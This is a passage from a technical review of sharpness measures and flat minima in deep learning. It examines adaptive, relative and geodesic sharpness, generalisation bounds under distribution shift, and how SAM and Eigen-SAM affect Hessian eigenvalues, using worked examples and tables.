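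Attention also has symmetries that adaptive sharpness does not account for. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, point out that attention uses the query matrix G and the key matrix H (not the Hessian) only through the product GHᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing G with GA⁻¹ and H with HAᵀ leaves this product unchanged. The value and output matrices have the same symmetry. In a single attention layer with four square matrices, half the dimensions of the weight space are therefore redundant.

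For example, let f(x) = (q₁k₁ + q₂k₂)x, with the same loss as before. Setting q = k = (1, 0) gives f(x) = x, and so does rotating both vectors by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71). The rotation lowers the top eigenvalue of H̃, which is 2(q₁²k₁² + q₂²k₂²), from 2 to 1, while the ordinary λmax stays at 2. Adaptive sharpness therefore changes under rotation, although it corrects for the rescaling that changes λmax.

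### Relative flatness and geodesic sharpness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues proposed an alternative flatness measure in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and developed it into relative flatness in *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020). Relative flatness accounts for the size of the weights as well as the curvature, and rescaling does not change it. In ordinary linear regression with squared error, the Hessian is the same for all weights, so λmax cannot distinguish between solutions. Relative flatness can, because in this case it reduces to the ridge regression penalty, the sum of the squared weights.

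Relative flatness also differs from the other measures in using only one layer of the network. *FAM* (2023), which turns it into a training penalty, explains that flatness in that layer corresponds to robustness against noise in the features the layer produces. Petzka and colleagues connect relative flatness to generalisation under explicit conditions on the data and the features, whereas *FAM* notes that adaptive SAM has no such theoretical connection. The experimental support is narrower. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the reported correlation as coming from a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

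Da Silva and colleagues propose geodesic sharpness to deal with the full symmetry of attention:

1. Treat all weight settings related by the symmetry as a single point.
2. Choose a way of measuring distance, called a metric, that gives the same result for every equivalent copy.
3. Discard the part of each perturbation that only moves between equivalent copies.
4. Follow the remaining perturbation along a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line under the chosen metric, and record the largest rise in loss within the limit ρ.

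Replacing the geodesics with straight lines produces the existing adaptive measures. Da Silva and colleagues report that the higher-order terms were crucial for recovering a correlation with generalisation, and that this correlation was strong for transformers on image and text tasks. They define generalisation as the difference between training and test performance, so a strong correlation with it does not imply a strong correlation with OOD accuracy.

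The choice of metric remains open, and Da Silva and colleagues use two. One divides the change in each weight by that weight's size, and the other multiplies the change by the size of the weight it is paired with in the product. In the f(x) = abx example, geodesic sharpness at every point where ab = 1 is (e^(√2ρ) − 1)²/2 under the first metric and ρ² under the second. These are nearly equal for small ρ, but at ρ = 0.5 they are 0.53 and 0.25, while ordinary adaptive sharpness is 0.35. All three measures are invariant to rescaling, so invariance alone cannot determine which to use.

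### Confidence and the scale of the logits

A classifier can also become flatter without changing any of its classifications. For each input, it outputs one number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, converts the logits into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of p, the probability of the correct class.

With two classes, let the margin z be the correct class's logit minus the other's. The correct class then has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the second derivative of the loss with respect to z is p(1 − p), the same factor as in Omae and colleagues' formulas earlier. This derivative is about 0.105 at a margin of 2, where p is 0.88, and 0.0067 at a margin of 5, where p is 0.993.

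Multiplying the final layer's weights and biases by 2.5 raises a margin of 2 to 5. This changes no classification in any domain, so OOD accuracy stays the same, but the curvature with respect to the final layer falls to about a sixteenth of its original value. In earlier layers, the larger final weights amplify the effect of each perturbation, which partly offsets the fall, but the main part of the curvature still drops to about 40%.

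Colored MNIST shows how this can favour a spurious feature. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training images, and digit shape in 75%. A classifier with a single weight on colour, coded as +1 or −1, gives its chosen class a probability of 0.85 when trained to its minimum, so its curvature is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.128. The equivalent shape classifier has a curvature of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.188. Colour gives the flatter minimum because it predicts the training labels better, although it scores only 10% in the test domain. Elementwise adaptive scaling, which multiplies each curvature by the squared weight, reverses the order, giving 0.38 for colour and 0.23 for shape. This reversal depends on the two percentages, so it should not be treated as a general result.

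Adaptive sharpness still depends on the model's confidence. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that it changes with the scale of the weights in a linear classifier with no training errors. Under cross-entropy, it keeps falling towards zero as training continues. For a one-weight classifier, the average-case version is proportional to p(1 − p)z², where p is the predicted probability and z is the margin. This expression is 0.42 at a margin of 2, 0.17 at 5 and 0.005 at 10.

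Logit normalisation, which Andriushchenko and colleagues take from Tsuzuku and colleagues (2020), divides each input's logits by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the loss. The logits (3, 0, −3) and (6, 0, −6) both become (1.22, 0, −1.22), so multiplying the output layer by a constant no longer changes the loss. It also removes any real information in the overall size of the logits. With only two classes it removes too much, because the normalised margin is always 2 or −2 and the loss depends only on whether the answer is right.

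Normalisation can reverse the sign of the correlation between sharpness and test error. In one set of 56 vision transformers, Andriushchenko and colleagues found a correlation (τ) of −0.44 between average-case adaptive sharpness and ImageNet test error without normalisation, and 0.44 with it, at the same perturbation radius.

### Why the right measure depends on the data

After controlling for rescaling and confidence, we still have to choose between average-case and worst-case sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare the two in a diagonal linear network, which extends the two-weight example to many inputs. The network predicts Σ βᵢxᵢ, where each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ. They assume whitened data, meaning the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled.

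At a minimum with zero loss, the Hessian splits into two-by-two blocks, one for each coefficient. Up to a constant factor, each block has the eigenvalues uᵢ² + vᵢ² and 0, as in the two-weight example. λmax is the largest value of uᵢ² + vᵢ² and the trace is the sum over all coefficients, so both change under rescaling.

We can remove this dependence by scaling the perturbation of uᵢ by √(|uᵢ|/|vᵢ|) and that of vᵢ by √(|vᵢ|/|uᵢ|). (Andriushchenko and colleagues print these two factors the other way round, but their results require this order.) Average-case sharpness then becomes the ℓ1 norm of β, the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness becomes the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute coefficient. With the usual elementwise scaling, average-case sharpness becomes the squared ℓ2 norm, the sum of the squared coefficients, and worst-case sharpness becomes the squared ℓ∞ norm.

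The table compares two predictors: A with coefficients (3, 0, 0, 0) and B with coefficients (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Sharpness measure | Reduces to | A | B | Flatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case, special scaling | ℓ1 norm | 3 | 4 | A |
| Worst-case, special scaling | ℓ∞ norm | 3 | 1 | B |
| Average-case, elementwise | squared ℓ2 norm | 9 | 4 | B |
| Worst-case, elementwise | squared ℓ∞ norm | 9 | 1 | B |

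A small ℓ1 norm is a better indicator of good generalisation when only a few inputs affect the label, and a small ℓ∞ norm is better when every input contributes a little. The ℓ1 norm suits the first case because keeping it small favours predictors with few large coefficients. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that no sharpness measure correlates with good generalisation on every data distribution.

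They tested this on 200 diagonal networks with 200 coefficients each, on a task where 90% of the true coefficients were zero. The trace with the special scaling closely followed the ℓ1 norm and predicted test loss better than the ordinary trace did, with a τ of around 0.8. The correspondingly scaled λmax could move in the opposite direction to the trace. The experiment matters because the formulas assume fully whitened data, which allow only one β with zero loss and so leave no different predictors to compare.

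Da Silva and colleagues analysed the same kind of network and found that geodesic sharpness also depends on the choice of metric. When β is close enough to the least-squares solution, their first metric gives a multiple of the largest squared coefficient. Their second metric gives a multiple of the distance between β and that solution.

The norms are also limited as predictors of OOD accuracy, because swapping two coefficients leaves all of them unchanged. A predictor that puts its one large coefficient on colour therefore has the same sharpness as one that puts it on shape, even when colour stops predicting the label in the test domain.

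## Why would a flat minimum tolerate a change of distribution?

The usual explanation compares the training loss and the test loss to two valleys of similar shape. The change in the data shifts the test valley sideways, so the weights at the bottom of the training valley sit partway up the side of the test valley. The test loss there is still low if the valley is wide, but high if it is narrow. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, credit this argument to Izmailov and colleagues (2018), who made it about training and test data in general. Cha and colleagues conjecture that flatness matters even more on an unseen domain, because the two loss surfaces then differ more.

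### The displaced minimum

Suppose that training has ended at some setting of the weights. Let g be the gradient of the test loss at that point and H the Hessian of the test loss. A small step δ changes the test loss by approximately

gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

If all the eigenvalues of H are positive, this expression is lowest where its derivative, g + Hδ, is zero. The test minimum therefore lies at the displacement δ = −H⁻¹g. Substituting this value back gives the excess test loss, which is how much higher the test loss is at the trained weights than at its own minimum:

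excess = ½ δᵀHδ = ½ gᵀH⁻¹g

The two expressions are equal, but they change in opposite directions as curvature rises. In a network with one weight, if the displacement is fixed at 0.1, raising the curvature from 10 to 100 raises the excess from 0.05 to 0.5. If the gradient is fixed at 1, the same rise in curvature lowers the excess from 0.05 to 0.005, because the test minimum is now 0.01 away instead of 0.1. The two-valley picture assumes a fixed displacement.

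In linear regression, depending on how the data shift, either the distance the minimum moves or the gradient at the old minimum can be the same at any curvature. Let the model predict wx and let the loss be half the squared error, so that the curvature H is the mean square of x in the test domain. Suppose the correct coefficient is 2 in the training domain and 2.1 in the test domain. The minimum then moves by 0.1 whatever the value of H, so the excess test loss at w = 2 increases with curvature. Now suppose the coefficient stays at 2, but a hidden cause adds a term to the test labels whose average product with x is 1. The gradient at w = 2 is then −1 whatever the value of H, and the best-fitting coefficient is 2 + 1/H. Higher curvature moves this coefficient closer to 2, and the excess loss decreases.

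Some shifts fix neither the gradient of the test loss nor the distance to the nearest test minimum. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx from the previous section, the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both compute f(x) = x despite their very different λmax values. Suppose the correct output in the test domain is 1.1x. Both networks then have an excess loss of 0.005. The gradient of the test loss is about seven times as long at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), but the nearest test minimum is about seven times closer, and the two effects cancel. This shift fixes how much the function must change, so the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights doesn't affect the excess loss.

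The argument for flatness therefore also assumes that the shift moves the minimum about equally far for all the networks being compared. Nobody can check this from the training data, because g and H are both computed from the test loss.

### Many weights and many directions

With more than one weight, the excess loss depends on the direction of the displacement as well as its length. If δᵢ is the displacement along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ, the excess loss is half the sum of λᵢδᵢ². For a displacement of length r, it is at most r²λmax/2, and it reaches that value only if the shift moves the minimum along the direction of greatest curvature.

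Whether λmax or the trace better predicts the rise in loss depends on the direction in which the minimum moves, as the two hypothetical spectra from the section on measurement show. Spectrum A has one eigenvalue of 10 and 99 of 0.1, and spectrum B has 20 eigenvalues of 5 and 80 of zero. A displacement of 0.1 along the top eigenvector raises the loss by 0.05 under A and by 0.025 under B, which has the smaller λmax. A displacement of the same size in a random direction raises it on average by 0.001 under A, which has the smaller trace, and by 0.005 under B. There is no general reason to expect a change of camera or hospital to move the minimum along the top eigenvector.

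If the shift fixes the gradient instead, the excess is half the sum of gᵢ²/λᵢ, and the smallest eigenvalues matter most. Under spectrum A, a gradient of length 0.1 gives an excess of 0.0005 if it points along the steepest direction and 0.05 if it points along one of the flat ones. Under spectrum B, if the gradient points along a direction with zero curvature, the test loss has no nearby minimum and keeps falling in that direction until terms beyond the quadratic approximation become significant. This limits the derivation, because nearly all the Hessian eigenvalues of a trained classifier are close to zero and some are negative.

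### The training Hessian is not the test Hessian

Researchers measure λmax on the training loss and hope that the test loss has similar curvature. A regression with two inputs shows how this can fail. In the training domain, the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.01. In the test domain, both have a variance of 1. For uncorrelated inputs with mean zero, the Hessian's eigenvalues are these variances, so curvature along the second input is 100 times larger in the test domain, even though λmax is 1 in both.

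The training data hardly constrain the second input's weight because that input barely varies in training. If the weight is wrong by 0.5, the error adds 0.00125 to the training loss and 0.125 to the test loss, a hundred times as much. The training loss is flat in this direction only because the training data contain little information about it, and the error raises the loss much more when the input varies in the test data.

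Cha and colleagues compared the loss surfaces of the training domains and the unseen domain on PACS. For each choice of unseen domain, they took three sets of weights from the end of an ERM run and plotted both losses over the plane through them. The ERM weights lay near the edge of a flat region of the training loss. The average of the three lay near the centre of the low region on both surfaces. The two low regions therefore overlapped, which supports part of the usual explanation.

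The same plots show that the valley moves upwards as well as sideways when the domain changes. The lowest loss marked is below 0.001 on the training domains, but on the unseen domain it is 0.10 for photographs, 0.58 for art, 0.73 for sketches and 1.08 for cartoons. Moving to the centre of the valley cannot remove this increase. A lower minimum may exist outside the plotted plane, but it would be further away than a purely sideways shift suggests.

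Cha and colleagues also measured the average rise in loss at a given distance from the weights, on both the training domains and the unseen one. Their own method, SWAD, averages the weights over many consecutive training steps. On PACS, its weights were flatter than those from ERM, SAM and two other averaging schemes in every comparison, so the network that was flattest on the training data was also flattest on the test data. This removes one objection for this dataset, but it does not show that the displacement was the same for every method.

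### Bounds in which shift and sharpness add

A generalisation bound is a proven upper limit on the test loss that holds with a chosen probability over the draw of the training data. If flatness protects against a change of distribution, we might expect such a bound to contain a term that multiplies sharpness by the size of the shift, so that the same shift raises the bound more for a sharp network than for a flat one.

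Cha and colleagues prove a bound for any setting of the weights, with the loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

test loss < robust risk + ½ (average divergence) + √((v ln(m/v) + ln(N/q)) / m)

- The robust risk is the highest training loss within a distance γ of the weights. At a minimum, it is approximately the training loss plus γ²λmax/2 when γ is small.
- The divergence between a training domain and the test domain is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of inputs. It lies between 0 and 2, and the bound averages it over the training domains.
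- The square root is a confidence term, which allows for the limited number of training examples, m. N is the number of small regions, with a size set by γ, needed to cover the space of possible weights. v is the VC dimension of such a region (the largest number of inputs that its networks can label in every possible way), taken for the region where the term is largest. q is the chosen probability that the bound fails.

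The proof in the appendix of *SWAD* first shows that moving from the training distribution to the test distribution raises the loss by at most half the divergence. This bound holds for any two functions compared on the two distributions, so it does not depend on the weights and is the same for a flat network and a sharp one. The proof then shows that the loss on the training distribution exceeds the robust risk by at most the confidence term. Flatness enters only in this second step, which concerns ordinary generalisation from a finite sample to the distribution that produced it, with no change of domain.

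The bound is also far too loose to be useful on the datasets in question. When sketches are the unseen domain, sketch-like images have a probability near 1 in the test domain and near 0 in the others, so the divergence is close to 2 and the shift term close to 1, which is already the highest possible loss. The confidence term is much larger, because Cha and colleagues use a network of about 23 million weights and PACS has only about 10,000 images. If the space of possible weights is ten times as wide as γ, N is 10 to the power of 23 million, and ln N alone makes the confidence term about 73.

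A second theorem bounds the gap between the test loss of the weights that minimise the robust risk and the lowest test loss that any weights could reach. The bound includes the robust risk minus the lowest training loss, the full average divergence and two confidence terms. Cha and colleagues conclude that seeking flat minima reduces the gap, but the theorem bounds the gap for only one solution and does not prove that a sharper solution has a larger one.

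Both theorems assume that a single function gives the correct label in every domain. This assumption excludes Colored MNIST, where the relation between colour and label reverses in the test domain. Cha and colleagues note that an extra term could account for different labelling functions, but it would be separate from the rest of the proof, so it too would just be added to the bound.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization*, bring in λmax more directly. (They are not the group that proposed Rényi sharpness.) Their method, FAD, uses a penalty that combines two measures over all points within a distance ρ of the weights. One is the largest rise in the loss, with weight α. The other is ρ times the largest gradient, with weight 1 − α. At the bottom of a quadratic valley, the largest rise is ρ²λmax/2 and the largest gradient is ρλmax, so the penalty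 equals

ρ²λmax(1 − α/2)

With λmax = 10, ρ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, this is 0.075. The bound is the sum of the training loss, the penalty, a shift term and two terms that depend on the sample size. The shift term is the largest difference, over all pairs of networks with the given architecture, between how much the two networks disagree on the training distribution and how much they disagree on the test distribution. It therefore has the same value for every trained network, and Zhang and colleagues note that training cannot influence it. They infer that lowering the training loss and the penalty improves generalisation to the test data, but the bound shows only that this lowers two of its terms.

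The largest term depends on the length of the weight vector. In the PACS example, this term is about 52 when the weights are ten times as long as ρ, and about 59 for a network with weights twice that length. If the loss cannot exceed 1, this difference of 7 is far larger than any difference in the networks' training losses, so ranking networks by this bound would largely mean ranking them by weight length.

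The left-hand side of the bound also differs from the test loss of the trained network, because Zhang and colleagues average the loss over random noise in the weights, with a total length of about ρ. Averaging changes the loss by roughly half the noise variance per weight times the trace of the test Hessian. If that trace is positive, the bound also holds for the trained network, but the sign of the trace again depends on data from the unseen domain. Finally, Zhang and colleagues assume pure covariate shift and that some setting of the weights reproduces the relation between input and label exactly.

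### A bound with a tolerance for small shifts

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, criticise the earlier theory for saying little about the Hessian, and they try to connect sharpness to the shift itself. They divide the space of all input-label pairs into K cells. A network is robust with constant ε if its loss at any point differs by at most ε from its loss at a training example in the same cell. If no loss exceeds M, then with n training examples

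test loss ≤ training loss + M·d + 2ε + 3M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/q)) / n)

Here d is the sum, over all cells, of the absolute difference between the share of training examples and the share of test examples in each cell. A shift that only moves examples within their cells leaves d at zero. Larger cells keep more of the shift out of d but raise ε, so the choice of cells links the shift to the network's robustness, although the terms add once the cells are fixed.

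In Colored MNIST, the loss of a classifier that uses only colour depends on just the colour and the label, so four cells, one for each combination, give ε = 0. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images, so d is 1.5. For a shape classifier that uses only whether the digit is below 5, four cells based on that property and the label also give ε = 0. This property agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain, so d is zero apart from sampling error. With 50,000 training images and q = 0.05, the last term of the bound is about 0.05M for both classifiers. The bound is therefore clearly lower for the shape classifier, which is the correct ranking. But the difference comes entirely from d, which we can compute only with labelled examples from the test domain. Sharpness plays no part because ε is zero for both classifiers.

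Sharpness enters when Zou and colleagues bound ε. Their measure is a form of Petzka and colleagues' relative flatness, the squared length of the trained weights times the trace of the Hessian:

κ = ‖w‖² · tr(H)

A one-weight regression shows why such a product might measure robustness. If the prediction is wx and the loss is half the squared error, the curvature is x² with respect to the weight and w² with respect to the input. Robustness depends on how the loss changes with the input, so it depends on w². The Hessian contains only x², and multiplying it by w² supplies the missing factor. The theorem does not involve λmax.

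The theorem states that ε is at most a multiple of κ plus a remainder, under strong assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs. The hidden weights are random and stay fixed, and training changes only the output weights.
- Within each cell, the curvature of the loss with respect to the input changes at a limited rate. A ReLU's slope jumps where the unit switches on, so this requires cells in which no hidden unit switches, and small cells make K large.
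- In each cell, the training example with the highest loss lies close to a point where the loss is at its lowest for that cell.

Even then, the result holds only with a certain probability over the random hidden weights, and the factor multiplying κ can grow with the number of training examples. The result does not cover the networks that people train on DomainBed.

Zou and colleagues also analyse ridge regression, which adds the penalty βθ²/2 to the loss, where θ is the weight. With one input whose mean square and mean product with the label are both 1, the fitted weight is 1/(1 + β). The measures of sharpness then disagree:

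| Penalty β | Fitted weight | λmax, loss alone | λmax, penalised objective | κ, penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

A stronger penalty makes the solution flatter as measured by κ, sharper as measured by the λmax of the penalised objective, and no different as measured by the λmax of the loss alone. So a theorem about κ does not imply the same result for λmax.

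Even the claim that κ falls is true in general only for large β. With D weights, the penalty adds Dβ to the trace, but the proof adds only β. For example, with 50 weights and training inputs that vary in a single direction with curvature 1, κ rises from 1 to 12.75 as β goes from 0 to 1.

In their regression experiment, Zou and colleagues trained on 50 examples and then rotated the true coefficient vector by up to 180 degrees to create test domains. As the penalty strength β increased from 0 to 2, the rise in test loss became smaller. Above about β = 4, the models underfitted and did badly on both training and test domains.

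Shrinkage explains this pattern without any appeal to flatness. Suppose the fitted vector is s times the true training vector, which has length 1, and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. The mean squared error after a rotation by angle a is s² − 2s·cos a + 1. As a increases from 0 to 180 degrees, the error rises from 0 to 4 for s = 1 and from 0.25 to 2.25 for s = 0.5, but stays at 1 for s = 0. The model with s = 0 is the least affected by this shift and has a κ of zero, but it is useless because it always predicts zero.

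This bound is also loose in practice. To compare it with an older one, Zou and colleagues trained classifiers on 500 synthetic examples with a spurious feature, using K = 1,000. With these values, the last term alone is about 5M, five times the highest possible loss, and bringing it below M would take more than 12,500 examples. Unlike the older bound, theirs does not grow with the size of the network, which is an improvement. But they varied network size and the strength of the spurious correlation, so the comparison did not test whether the bound can rank networks by sharpness. For that, they rely on separate plots of sharpness against accuracy, including one on rotated digits.

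### Why an upper bound is not a predictor

Adding any non-negative quantity to a valid upper bound leaves it valid. If the test loss is at most B, it is also at most B + λmax, even if curvature has nothing to do with generalisation. So the presence of a term proves little unless the bound would fail without it. In Cha and colleagues' first bound, the ordinary training loss and a standard confidence term for the full weight space can replace the robust risk, and the resulting bound contains no measure of sharpness.

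A bound also limits the loss only from above. Two networks with bounds of 0.3 and 0.9 could have test losses of 0.25 and 0.10. Both bounds would be correct, but they would rank the networks in the wrong order. Ranking networks by their bounds is reliable only if the slack, which is the difference between a bound and the true loss, differs less between networks than the bounds do. None of the three papers proves this.

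Rescaling shows that a difference in the bound between two minima can come entirely from slack, the gap between the bound and the test loss. In the two-weight example, moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises the robust risk at γ = 0.1 by about 0.49. The bound's other terms do not depend on the chosen weights, so the bound rises by the same amount, while the test loss does not change.

A tight bound could still support the weaker claim from the opening section, that the flattest networks are guaranteed to do well, but only if the shift term were small. If scans from two hospitals had a divergence of 0.1, the shift would add at most 0.05 to the loss, and a flat network with a low training loss would be guaranteed to do well as long as the confidence term was also small. As the divergence grows, the guarantee weakens by the same amount for flat and sharp networks. The theorem therefore does not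 support Cha and colleagues' conjecture that flatness matters more under a change of domain than without one.

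## What does sharpness-aware minimisation do to the Hessian?

Training with SAM usually produces a network with a lower λmax than the same recipe without SAM. The size of the reduction depends on the learning rate, batch size and stage of training, because the SAM update does not minimise λmax directly.

### From the objective to the update

The ideal SAM objective is to choose weights w that minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ:

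min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

Finding the true maximum would require a separate search at every training step, so Foret and colleagues make two approximations. They replace the loss around w with a straight-line approximation, which is highest in the direction of the gradient g. This gives the perturbation ρg/‖g‖. They then treat this perturbation as a constant when they differentiate the perturbed loss, although it depends on w through g. The resulting update has four steps:

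1. Draw a batch of training examples and compute the gradient g of its loss at w.
2. Move to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient of the same batch's loss at this new point.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary training step using the gradient from step 3.

Each SAM update needs two backpropagations, so Foret and colleagues let the networks without SAM train for up to twice as many epochs. In an initial experiment, they kept the terms that the second approximation drops. To their surprise, this made the results worse, which suggests that SAM's success does not come simply from approximating its objective well.

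The loss (10x² + y²)/2 has a Hessian with eigenvalues 10 and 1. At (0.1, 1) its gradient is (1, 1). With ρ = 0.1, SAM moves to about (0.171, 1.071), where the gradient is about (1.71, 1.07). Compared with gradient descent, SAM's update is therefore 71% larger along the steep direction but only 7% larger along the shallow one. On any quadratic loss, SAM multiplies the component of the starting gradient g along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 + ρλ/‖g‖. SAM uses a linear approximation to look for the highest loss within the radius ρ. Here it finds a point with a loss of 0.719, close to the true maximum of 0.725.

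SAM can lower λmax only if the Hessian varies, so it cannot do so on a quadratic loss, whose Hessian is the same everywhere. The two-weight network f(x) = abx has its minima along the curve ab = 1, and the Hessian of its loss varies along that curve. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so a run that reaches (2, 0.5) stays there, with a λmax of 4.25.

Under SAM the weights never quite settle, because each update uses the gradient at a point a distance ρ away. They keep moving back and forth across the curve, and each step shrinks a² − b² by a fraction of about 2ηρ², where η is a small learning rate. With η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the difference halves in about 3,500 steps, which lowers λmax to about 2.7. The weights slowly approach (1, 1), where λmax is 2. As in the rescaling argument, this fall in λmax hardly changes the network's predictions.

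### Curvature at a minimum, gradient length elsewhere

At a minimum, the ideal objective is approximately the loss plus ρ²λmax/2, by the rule from the opening section. Where the gradient is not zero and ρ is small, the objective is approximately

L + ρ‖g‖ + (ρ²/2) · (curvature along g)

At (0.1, 1) in the quadratic example, the gradient term is 0.141 and the curvature term is 0.028. The gradient term is larger whenever ‖g‖ exceeds ρ/2 times the curvature along g, so SAM mostly penalises steep slopes when far from a minimum.

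This also matters late in training, because SAM uses batch gradients, which need not vanish when the gradient of the full loss does. *SAM operates far from home* (Agarwala and Dauphin, 2023) tracks the length of these batch gradients in a large convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Without SAM, the length was steady for the first half of training and then fell to about a quarter of that value. With SAM, it hardly changed, especially at larger ρ.

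*Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Luo, Truong and colleagues, 2025) derives a continuous-time approximation of SAM with random batches. Its average motion has three terms, which reduce the loss, the length of the batch gradients, and the curvature of each batch's loss along its own gradient. On a small network trained on handwritten digits, this approximation tracked the actual λmax much more closely than an earlier version without the curvature term.

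The gradient term can also lower λmax. In the two-weight network, the gradient has length |ab − 1| · √(a² + b²), so while the loss is above zero, penalising this length also pushes down a² + b². A measured fall in λmax therefore does not show which term produced it.

Luo and colleagues tested the two explanations separately with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Reverse-SAM perturbs the weights against the gradient instead of along it, which leaves the curvature term unchanged. It should therefore work as well as SAM if SAM's benefit arises near minima, where curvature dominates. Another variant adds ρ times the gradient's length to the loss, and should match SAM if that term accounts for all of SAM's benefit. SAM reached 95.5% test accuracy, the gradient penalty 95.0% and Reverse-SAM 94.4%. In their main comparison, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reached 94.8% with the same architecture.

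Neither explanation is sufficient alone. But Reverse-SAM is an imperfect test of the curvature explanation, because it reverses the sign of the gradient term and so rewards steep slopes wherever the gradient is not zero. Its poor result may reflect this reward, and does not show that the curvature term is useless.

### λmax or the trace?

Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, prove which minima different versions of SAM favour when ρ and the learning rate are very small. They assume the minima form a connected surface along which the weights can drift, such as the curve ab = 1.

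| Method | Quantity it minimises among the minima |
|---|---|
| Minimise the loss at the worst perturbation | λmax |
| Minimise the loss at a perturbation along the gradient | smallest non-zero eigenvalue |
| Minimise the average loss over random perturbations | trace |
| SAM update, all training data in each batch | λmax |
| SAM update, one example in each batch | trace |

The second row shows that perturbing the weights along the gradient can undermine the aim of reducing λmax. An optimiser that fully minimised the perturbed loss could place the weights just beside a minimum, where the gradient points along the least curved direction. The perturbed loss would then be low even if λmax were huge. The actual SAM update avoids this because it treats the perturbation as a constant. Following the gradient and holding the perturbation constant are each misleading approximations alone, but together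 they restore the original aim when every batch contains all the data.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with the loss F₁x₃² + F₂x₄², where F₁ and F₂ are positive functions of two other weights, x₁ and x₂, and F₁ is the larger. The loss is zero whenever x₃ and x₄ are zero, and the two curvatures there are proportional to F₁ and F₂. Full-batch SAM moved x₁ and x₂ to the point where F₁ is smallest. Gradient descent on the loss measured after a step up the gradient reached the point where F₂ is smallest, and single-example SAM reached the point where F₁ + F₂ is smallest.

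Single-example SAM behaves differently because the terms with F₁ and F₂ come from different examples. Each example's loss therefore has only one curved direction, so its gradient must point along that direction and its λmax equals its trace. Lowering the average λmax across examples then lowers the trace of the full Hessian. The same holds for any model with a single output that fits every example exactly under squared error.

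This difference can change which of two networks SAM favours. Of the two hypothetical spectra in the section on measurement, full-batch SAM would favour B, which has the smaller λmax, while single-example SAM would favour A, which has the smaller trace.

Ordinary training uses neither extreme. Foret and colleagues split each batch among several processors, each of which computes its own perturbation, and this improves the results. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) defines the objective as an average over small groups of m examples and describes a small m as essential to improving generalisation. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) also notes that smaller batches work better in practice. The version of SAM that provably minimises λmax is therefore not the one that generalises best, so λmax is a doubtful explanation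 for the gains.

Both theorems also assume idealised conditions. Cross-entropy has no exact minimum for a classifier that gets every training example right, because the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. The drift is also slow, taking a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηρ²), as in the two-weight example.

### How the gradient comes to miss the top eigenvector

SAM lowers λmax through its curvature term only if the perturbation points roughly along the top eigenvector. In full-batch training, this alignment can develop by itself. On the quadratic loss above, with η = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the first steps almost remove the steep component of the gradient. But as the gradient shrinks, the factor 1 + ρλ/‖g‖ grows until the steps overshoot in the steep direction. Eventually x alternates between 0.033 and −0.033 while y shrinks to zero, which leaves the gradient entirely along the top eigenvector.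 Wen and colleagues prove that such alignment also develops near a surface of minima, for full batches and for batches of one example, but note that it need not occur for batch sizes in between.

Luo and colleagues measured how closely SAM's perturbation aligns with the top eigenvector. They rescale the perturbation to length 1, and the score is 1 minus its distance from the nearer of the two unit vectors along that eigenvector. The score is 1 for a perfect match and −0.41 for a perpendicular perturbation. In the quadratic example, the gradient (1, 1) is at 45 degrees to the top eigenvector and scores 0.23. For a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, they plot the score throughout training and describe the alignment as poor. SAM also failed to lower λmax efficiently in that run.

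Their remedy, Eigen-SAM, adds the missing direction:

1. Every 100 steps, estimate the top eigenvector v with five rounds of power iteration.
2. Remove the part of v that lies along the current gradient, and keep the perpendicular part, v⊥.
3. Perturb the weights by ρ(g/‖g‖ + αv⊥), choosing the sign of v so that it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with g.
4. Take the training step with the gradient at the perturbed point, as in SAM.

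In the quadratic example, v is (1, 0) and v⊥ is (0.5, −0.5). With α = 0.2, the perturbation changes from (0.071, 0.071) to (0.081, 0.061), and its alignment score rises from 0.23 to 0.37. Eigen-SAM takes only slightly longer than SAM, at about 2.05 to 2.1 times the running time of SGD compared with 2 times for SAM.

The table gives the test accuracy on CIFAR-100, in per cent:

| Network | SGD | SAM | Eigen-SAM |
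|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74.6 | 77.4 | 78.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 79.0 | 79.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 88.6 | 89.5 | 89.8 |

Luo and colleagues also compared the full Hessian spectra of two ResNet-18 networks after training on CIFAR-100, one with SAM and the other with Eigen-SAM. The Eigen-SAM network had a smaller λmax, a smaller trace and more eigenvalues close to zero. Luo and colleagues conclude that the lower curvature explains the Eigen-SAM network's better accuracy.

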